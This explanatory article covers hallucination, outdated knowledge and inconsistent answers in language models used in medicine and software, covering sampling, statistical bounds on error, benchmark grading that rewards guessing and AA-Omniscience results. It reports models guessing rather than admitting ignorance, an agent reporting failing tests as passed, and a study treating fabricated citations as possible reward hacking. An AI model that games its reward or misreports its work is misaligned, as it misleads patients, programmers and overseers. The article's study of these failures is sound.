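# Hallucination, outdated knowledge and inconsistent answers in language models used for healthcare and software engineering

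## What are these failures, and why do medicine and software feel them differently?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Doctors use them to summarize records and draft letters, patients ask them about symptoms, and programmers use them to write and fix much of their code. In any of these uses, the model can produce a statement that is false or out of date. It can also give different answers to the same question.

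### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one and appends it, and the computation runs again on the slightly longer text. If x is the user's prompt and w₁ … wₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

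P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The formula has no term for truth. True sentences often get a high probability as a side effect, because people tend to write a true sentence more often than any particular false one.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a vast set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the first stage, pretraining, as learning to predict the next word over a large body of unlabeled text. Nobody has marked which sentences in that text are correct, which are jokes and which are out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, so no developer repeats it every time a medical society revises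 a guideline.

Post-training then turns the raw predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on whether the output is correct. A program can check this, for instance by running the generated code against tests. Medicine differs from software here because a program can grade multiple-choice questions about treatment, but it cannot grade a treatment plan for a particular patient the way a test suite grades a function.

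The picking step, which engineers call sampling, usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens for a drug dose have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the first candidate every time, even if that dose is wrong. User documentation from the University of Virginia describes settings of 0.1 to 0.3 as more deterministic and 0.8 to 1.0 as more varied.

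A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Its context window is the text it can refer back to while generating, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to working memory. For example, general pharmacology is stored in the weights, while a patient's record pasted into the prompt is in the context window. Developers can also fetch current documents and add them to the window when a question arrives (retrieval grounding), without changing the weights.

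A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as that model's cutoff, June 9, 2026 as its release date, and June 9, 2027 as the earliest date for its retirement. Anyone who uses it in the week before that retirement date will be relying on knowledge more than sixteen months old. Cutoffs also differ between products of the same company. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. A single date per model is itself a simplification. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, the date to which a model's knowledge of a given resource, such as Wikipedia, extends. The two can differ because a fresh collection of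 web pages contains many old copies of such resources.

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act, such as a browser, a memory or a terminal for running commands. It repeatedly plans, acts and reads the result. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs the tests and tries again. An agent can act on a false statement before anyone has read it.

### An invented fact, an expired fact and a changing answer

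By hallucination, most people mean an invented fact. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes a taxonomy of medical errors, which gives the example of a model recommending "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. The coding counterpart is a package hallucination, where the model writes a line that imports a software package nobody has published. In both cases, the invented name sounds like that of a real drug or package.

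Stale knowledge is information that was once correct but has since been superseded. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers calls for intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that they might be out of date, although 15 µg/dL had become the European Union's limit under rules of February 2024. The example is imperfect, since American and European standards can apply to different workers at the same time, but it still illustrates the problem.

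Programmers face the same problem when a model writes code that calls a function from a different version of a library than the one installed. For years, people used a function named `append` to add rows to a table in pandas, a popular Python library for data. Version 2.0 removed it in 2023, but a model whose training data include a decade of tutorials may well still use it.

Inconsistency becomes visible only when someone asks a model the same question more than once. A parent asks whether a feverish child should see a doctor tonight, and the model says to go now. Asked again an hour later, it says to wait until morning. A programmer asks twice for a function that averages a list, and one version handles an empty list while the other crashes on it. Causes include random sampling and small differences in the wording of the question. Some variation is harmless, because two differently written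 functions can both be correct. But "go now" and "wait until morning" cannot both be the right advice for the same child, so at least one answer must be wrong. Getting the same answer twice would not show that it was right.

These failures overlap. A model trained on both an old guideline and its replacement may produce the old one on some attempts and the new one on others, so its answers are inconsistent and sometimes outdated. An outdated guideline presented as current is also false, so it counts as a hallucination even though the model did not invent it.

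A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify errors by how the model responds when asked again. They repeat a question the model got wrong, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding hints. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a trick question: asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no variant produces either the correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If some variants produce an "I don't know" but none produces the correct answer, they do not count the case as a hallucination.

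The labels depend on how many rephrasings are tried. Another rephrasing can move an error from confabulation to semantic illusion by producing the correct answer, but later attempts can't move it back. The blood-lead error is probably a confabulation. Pęzik and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1's training data end around October 2023, before the European limit existed, so rewording could produce the new figure only by luck. A nurse who tested that answer by asking five times might get the same wrong threshold each time and become more confident in it.

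### False to the world, false to the source

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with the world, while a faithfulness error is one that conflicts with, or is missing from, the document the model was working from. Research on automatic summarization focused mostly on faithfulness errors, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness to the source as the opposite of hallucination. Because chatbots often answer without a source document, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counts both kinds of error as hallucination. More recent surveys keep the division, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) further splits factuality errors into contradictions of established knowledge and fabrications.

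*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple medical example, in which a summary states that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the source article reports that the agency approved it in 2019. The summary is both false and unfaithful to its source. A summary can also be true but unfaithful. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, a passage states that water has a smell and the summary states that it is odorless. The reverse is more troubling in a clinic, where an accurate summary of a withdrawn guideline is faithful to its source but gives outdated advice.

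Faithfulness errors range from obvious to nearly invisible. Kim, Jeong and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. They also reproduce a case in which a patient denies "edema", swelling that can occur anywhere in the body, but the summary says she denies leg swelling, a change few readers would notice. In software, the equivalent is an agent that reads a test log with two failures and reports that everything passed. A reader can catch all three errors by checking a document already at hand, but catching a factuality error requires looking at other sources.

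### The quarrel over the word

The term "hallucination" comes from psychiatry. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) presents the main objection to it, which is that the word implies faulty perception, and a language model working on text perceives nothing. *Confabulation* (2024) argues for the term in its title, which clinicians use for filling gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. "Confabulation" implies no sensory experience and may carry less stigma for people with mental illness, though it still compares the model to a patient.

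Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On this view, the same process produces true and false sentences, so a false one is not a malfunction. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that the concept does not fit a system that is not an agent, meaning something with intentions. This objection has less force against the weaker charge that the system merely lacks concern for truth. Post-training is a better defense, because developers now directly reward correct answers in some domains. "Indifferent to truth" describes a model trained this way less well than it describes a bare next-word predictor.

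Even so, "hallucination" remains the common term. It is useful when it means output presented as fact that is false or not supported by its stated source, which excludes answers such as "I don't know".

### The same failure in a clinic and in a codebase

Most bugs waste time, but a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction can kill a patient. Clinicians also can't return a patient to an earlier state, as programmers routinely do with code. Medical errors are more serious only on average, though, and many slips in clinical letters do no harm. Software runs infusion pumps and payment systems, and a security hole in a popular library can affect far more people than one bad prescription.

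Code also tends to fail early. Installing an invented package fails within seconds unless someone has published a package under that name, and the outdated pandas call stops with an error that names the missing function. Bad medical advice produces no error message. A patient wrongly told that an appointment can wait may recover anyway, or may get worse over several weeks for unrelated reasons, so the doctor can rarely trace the outcome back to the advice. Some software faults are as slow to appear as clinical errors. A rounding mistake or a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

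The two fields also differ in who can check the output. A professional programmer who asks for code can usually read it, and a colleague often reviews it too, but most patients cannot check a diagnosis. Kim, Jeong and colleagues add that medical errors use correct clinical vocabulary and appear logical, so it takes an expert to spot them. Clinicians have the expertise but little time, and checking uses up the time the tool was meant to save. Software is losing some of its advantage, because people with no training in programming now build applications by describing what they want, and they can judge the result no better than a patient can judge a prescription. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of over-reliance in general, with users trusting wrong outputs because they read fluently and confidently.

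The most important difference between the two fields is whether a model's output can be checked mechanically. A compiler accepts or rejects a program regardless of how persuasive its comments are, and a programmer can look up whether a registry lists a package. Tests are less conclusive because they cover only the cases someone thought of, and a model that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Even so, a programmer can run these checks and get a result that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

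Medicine has some checks of this kind. Prescribing software can compare a new drug with the recorded allergies, or a dose with the permitted range, and it would catch the amoxicillin error. It cannot determine whether this patient should start this drug. The evidence for that decision comes from trials on groups of people. The patient's own outcome arrives later and only once, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the drug. A doctor can compare the advice with the current guideline, but that takes reading and judgment, and the guideline may not cover a patient with three conditions at once. For most clinical statements there is no test to run at the moment of use, so people do most of the verification, which means checking a statement against something other than the model's own confidence.

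Inconsistent answers can be useful in programming, because a programmer can generate ten versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. A doctor who asks a clinical question ten times and gets one answer seven times and another three times has no test to choose between them, and the more frequent answer may be wrong.

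## Why do models state falsehoods instead of saying they do not know?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all in the wrong season, instead of saying it did not know. Their explanation, which they also published in *Nature* in April 2026, is that pretraining produces errors even from error-free text, and that developers then optimize models for tests on which guessing has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

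### Why a raw predictor makes errors

The plausible texts a model could produce can be divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The error rate of a base model, which has only been through pretraining, is the total probability it gives to texts in E. A model could have an error rate of zero by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting an error-free training text. But neither model would achieve the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of language, including sentences the model has never seen.

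Kalai and colleagues get their result by way of an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half the items in this test come from real text, all of it valid, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item. Any language model can take the test: compute the probability the model gives to the item, and label it valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that generates only valid text would therefore also do well at recognizing it, and where recognition is impossible, generation must go wrong too. The exact relation is:

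err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated texts that are errors, and err_iiv is the share of test items the model mislabels. The ratio |V|/|E| is very small when there are many more erroneous texts than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that falls above the cutoff and the share of real text that does.

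The proof considers two kinds of labeling error. If the model labels a false text as valid, it must give that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the labeling error. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 30% of real language. These texts are half as common in the test, so they add 15 points to the labeling error. With δ near zero, about 30% of the model's output also falls below the cutoff. Valid texts can account for very little of that 30%, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must be errors.

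The argument depends on δ being small, and there is good reason to expect that after pretraining. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. If a base model were badly calibrated at the cutoff, scaling some of its probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that adjustment. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found it well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The proof does not refer to the transformer (the network design behind current models) or to writing one word at a time.

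### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Knowing a million people's birthdays, for example, does not help anyone work out the next person's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the labeling error with the singleton rate, which is easier to count. It is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once in the training data.

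The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will be about people the model has never read about. A calibrated base model states the birthdays of such people about as often as real text does, with a 1 in 365 chance of getting each date right.

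With prompts and "I don't know" included, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to one question, which is 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ, or about 19% minus any miscalibration. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops below 8%. The bound cannot be raised much, because the same theorem shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate just under 20% in the billion-example case.

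The unavoidable errors fall on facts the model never read, not on facts it read once. The singletons are only used to estimate how many facts it never read. The number of patients in an obscure trial, or the name of an optional parameter in a little-used software library, is arbitrary in much the same way as a birthday. Whether two drugs interact is less arbitrary, because pharmacology gives a model something to generalize from.

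Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this result without prompts or abstention. In that version, the hallucination rate (the share of generated statements that are false) is at least the share of facts that appear once in the training data, minus miscalibration and two terms that are small when falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training set is large. For example, if half of the training posts about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and why appear only once, a calibrated model invents about half of the such posts it generates. The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contain no falsehoods, and that no unseen fact is notably more likely than the rest. Real data are messier, which should generally raise the hallucination rate, although predictable patterns, such as someone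 eating the same lunch every day, would lower it.

Despite the title, Kalai and Vempala warn that the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. They also point out that references to published articles usually appear many times in training data, so the theorem does not explain why models invent them. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations and must have another cause.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on models small enough to control completely. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films, varying how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the singleton rate, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also increased. They then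 repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make models overconfident about familiar facts, which reduced hallucination by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. The experiments with larger language models used fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, so they provide less evidence about pretraining at commercial scale.

Facts missing from the training data are only one source of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. Its training data wasn't missing anything it needed, but the model works on tokens rather than single letters and was poor at the task. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data.

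### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use the theory of computation to reach a much stronger conclusion, that no language model can avoid hallucinating. They number every possible language model and every possible question. They then define an imaginary "truth" in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's reply, and so on. Under this definition, every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question must differ from the replies of all models up to that number, every model is wrong infinitely often. More data or a different architecture doesn't help, because the list already includes the improved model.

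The proof is valid, but it constructs the correct answers so that they contradict the models, and nobody has shown that facts about drugs or software libraries fit this construction. It also defines hallucination very broadly, as any failure to reproduce the correct output, including a failure to finish a computation that would take exponential time. Read literally, this definition would count "I don't know" as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues nevertheless concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge such as a database.

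Even on its own terms, the result does not show how often errors occur. A model that fails only on questions longer than a million characters fails on infinitely many questions, but patients would never encounter those failures. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that even when the set of failures is infinite, its probability can be brought as close to zero as one likes, given suitable algorithms and enough good training data. For arbitrary facts, that may require more data than anyone will ever collect. But their result means that the problem lies in data and algorithms, which developers can improve, rather than in logic.

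Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. As their bound requires, this system is badly miscalibrated as a model of language. The statistical lower bound on hallucination therefore applies to a model that matches its training distribution, and the computability result applies to one that has to answer. A deployed assistant need not do either, but declining questions makes it less useful. A clinical assistant that declined every hard question would be safe, but clinicians would have no reason to use it.

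### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say when it does not know an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none, and even a guess with a 1% chance has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that says when it does not know will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, so developers who compete on these scores will tend to select the model that guesses.

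In a check of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software and counts a repair as successful if it passes the project's tests. A model that admits it could not fix the problem therefore scores zero, the same as one that confidently submits a broken patch. Letting models search for information does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still score higher than abstaining when the search finds no answer.

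Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would set a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1−t) points for a mistake, with one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know". For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

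| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip: a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from a confidence of two-thirds.)

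Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and earlier hallucination tests did so too. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold, and that the change should be made in the benchmarks people already compete on, since one more specialist test would be outweighed by all the others. They admit that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies by use. A programmer who will run the tests anyway loses little from a wrong guess and might set t quite low. For a child's drug dose, a threshold of 0.9 looks too lenient, and 0.99 would mean a penalty of 99 points for each wrong answer.

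The scheme rewards a model for acting on its confidence, which helps only if that confidence reflects its accuracy. It also suits short questions better than long documents, because the underlying theory counts both a discharge letter with one trivial slip and a letter with five dangerous ones as errors, without distinguishing between them.

### Do rewards really cause the guessing?

Arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under ordinary grading, but the evidence so far is mixed on whether this is what makes models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that grading amplifies it. It adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the bias toward guessing can enter through the training reward as well as through the benchmarks.

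Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, directly tested the incentive account using the invented references that the statistical floor does not explain. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine, divided equally among well-known works, obscure real works, and works that do not exist. Naboulsi put the hypotheses on public record before testing any model, then tested twelve saved versions of open-weight systems from different stages of training, later extending the set to fifteen.

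Post-training raised the rate of fabrication on these questions from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations, without changing the weights, raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A control prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without citations had a much smaller effect, so a request for more text does not explain the result. Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

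These findings fit the incentive account, but one registered prediction failed. If reward drives fabrication, post-training should have increased it most where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, and it did not, even when all fifteen models were included. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven". Models trained to follow instructions may instead supply references simply because someone asked for them. The low figure for base models may also be partly because they seldom produce citations. The automated judge sometimes failed to confirm works that do exist, so some of the fabrication rates are upper bounds, and only one person labeled the answers used to validate the judge. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes only the reward during training.

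The models Naboulsi tested almost never abstained, even when the prompt expressly permitted it. But in a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues that Naboulsi cites, more elaborate instructions raised frontier models' abstention rate on hard science problems from 0% to 27.3%. The proposed remedy of announcing a confidence threshold may therefore do little for a small model that hasn't been trained to use one.

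Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of words and must always produce some continuation. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model knows anything. Better grading could therefore teach it to produce the words "I don't know", but not when they apply. They cite as evidence their Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

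Part of this argument fails. A model that has to produce text can still abstain, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation. Kalai and colleagues also agree that base models will make errors, and their proof covers transformers too. The success of the Oracle shows that an outside check is sufficient where a complete store of facts exists, but not that other methods can't work, and most clinical decisions have no such store. The remaining claim is that a transformer contains no usable sign of its own ignorance, which researchers can test by looking inside one.

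### What happens inside a model before it answers

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights each. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones were open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacks the requested fact, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Just before the model produced its first token, they compared its scores for the likeliest token to begin an answer and the likeliest token to begin an abstention. The sign of the difference between these scores, which they call the margin, matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

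The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it ranked the answerable question higher 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, it still favored answering. The overall separation counts against the claim that transformers have no internal sign of not knowing. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the margin is only another statistic and not knowledge, but abstention requires only a statistic that separates the two kinds of question.

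Nguyen and colleagues looked for the source of the decision to answer or abstain by attaching an adjustable dial to every component of each network. They trained only the dials, first under pressure to keep components on and then under pressure to switch them off. The components that resisted the pressure form what they call the commit–abstain circuit, which makes up a median of 5.2% of a network's components. Components that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers and those that promote abstaining in later ones, so the signal to abstain comes after the signal to answer has built up.

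Amplifying the abstention components by a factor of up to three cut wrong commitments from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Amplifying the abstention components a thousandfold still did not eliminate wrong commitments, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated wrong abstentions.

Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Before the removal, the models wrongly declined about a third of the answerable questions, so on these questions they declined when they should have answered about as often as they answered when they should have declined. All ten models had already been through post-training, so the study cannot show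 whether rewards set the balance between these two errors.

The circuit contains more information about whether to answer than the models use. A small separate network using the circuit's activity as input correctly classified whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points more than the model's own margin, and cut wrong abstentions to 12.7% of answerable questions. It also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two collections of questions that were not used in training. These results concern when to abstain because a question has no answer, or none in the supplied text. The study does not address wrong answers to questions that have a correct one, such as the blood-lead question that Llama 3.1 answered with an outdated threshold.

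## How often do current models guess?

Questions in healthcare and software engineering usually have a correct answer, but the model may not know it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced a test for this case. It was developed at Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models and keeps adding results for new ones. In this closed-book test, models get no search tool or documents, so they can only answer from parametric knowledge or admit that they don't know.

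### How the test works

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in six domains that include health and software engineering. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" is unclear without the documentation page it refers to, so the system rewrote it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. An anatomy question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim into the lesser pelvis in adult males. Every question has one short, exact answer. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

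The model is instructed to say so if it does not know the answer, because that is better than a wrong answer. The instructions do not specify how much better, so the test lacks the explicit confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues recommend. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first supported a certain feature, the grader is instructed to mark "1.5" as incorrect because the reference answer is 1.5.0. But if a model says it does not know and then names two candidates, one of them right, the reply counts as not attempted. The answers graded incorrect therefore include some near misses and leave out some hedged guesses.

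With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy and the index are calculated over all the questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or with "I don't know".

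### What a 70% hallucination rate means

Suppose model A answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 70%. Of the other 32 questions, it answers about 22 (70%) wrongly and declines or partly answers the remaining 10. Its index is 68 minus 22, or about 46. Model B answers 48 questions correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives wrong answers to only about two of the other 52.

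| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| Declined or partly correct | 10 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 70% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong answers | 25% | 4% |
| Index | 46 | 46 |

When model A attempts an answer, it is wrong about a quarter of the time. The "70%" does not mean that seven in ten of its answers are false. The questions were also chosen for their difficulty, so the share of false answers should be lower on everyday questions.

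The two models tie on the index because it deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points, and model A's score falls to about −134 while model B's is about 29. A programmer whose compiler will reject a bad guess might still prefer model A, but a pharmacist probably would not.

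The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. If model A learned the answers to the ten questions it got neither right nor wrong, it would have 78 correct answers and the same 22 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, because it would have guessed on every question it still missed.

A model with little knowledge can also get a very low rate by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the results page that Artificial Analysis published in early September 2026. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the index. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, though all of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

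### The latest figures

Version 1.1 of the test replaced the original in October 2026. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' results page *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Newer rates for two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on their predecessors in September. The effort setting in the table controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

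| Model and effort setting | Date of result | Test version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | Early November 2026 | 1.1 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | Early November 2026 | 1.1 | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | November 17, 2026 | 1.1 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | November 17, 2026 | 1.1 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | Early November 2026 | 1.1 | About 69% (calculated) |
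| GPT-6 Astra, max | September 9, 2026 | 1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | September 9, 2026 | 1 | 92% |

The figure for Fable 5.1 follows from its other two scores. Accuracy minus the index gives the share of wrong answers, 68 − 46 = 22 points, and 22 is 69% of the 32 points it missed. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%. Model A is therefore close to a real system, and one of the most knowledgeable available. (By mid-November its successor, Fable 5.2, led on accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second.)

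Gemini 4 Argon resembles model B. It was not among the top three on the index, where third place scored 46. With a 4% rate, it therefore answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Per hundred questions, it gives about nine fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer false ones.

These rates vary widely among leading models released within months of each other, which suggests that developers largely control how often their models guess. OpenAI's own models also support this, since the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by four points, so the newer model did not become more cautious by giving up questions it could have answered. These comparisons don't show what the developers changed, so they can't settle whether rewards during training cause the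 guessing.

Models have improved a lot on this test. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found only three models with an index above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. By early September 2026, the top score on version 1 was 44, for GPT-6 Astra at high effort.

### Did version 1.1 change the rates?

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The new set has 3,000 questions. To create it, the firm removed old questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with 600 it had published, then corrected faulty questions and added new ones. The grader is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas the 2025 paper used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

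Removing easy questions should lower accuracy but hardly affect the hallucination rate, because the rate's denominator excludes questions that a model gets right. The new questions and the new grader could move the rate in either direction. Fable 5.1 at max effort has scores on both versions. On version 1, it had 67% accuracy and an index of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%, or 69% to 77% allowing for rounding. On version 1.1, the range is 65% to 73%. The change of version may have lowered its rate by up to 12 points, raised it by up to 4, or made no difference.

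Because of this uncertainty, the OpenAI figures in the table are not enough to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) guesses more than GPT-6 Astra (51%). The two results come from different versions of the test, and the gap is small enough that the new questions or the new grader might account for it.

### Health and software separately

Artificial Analysis breaks the index down by domain, and the software index further by programming language, but it does not break down the hallucination rate. The domain charts color each model by where its score falls between the worst and best in that domain. They can help someone choose a model for health questions, but they cannot show whether models guess more about drugs than about Python.

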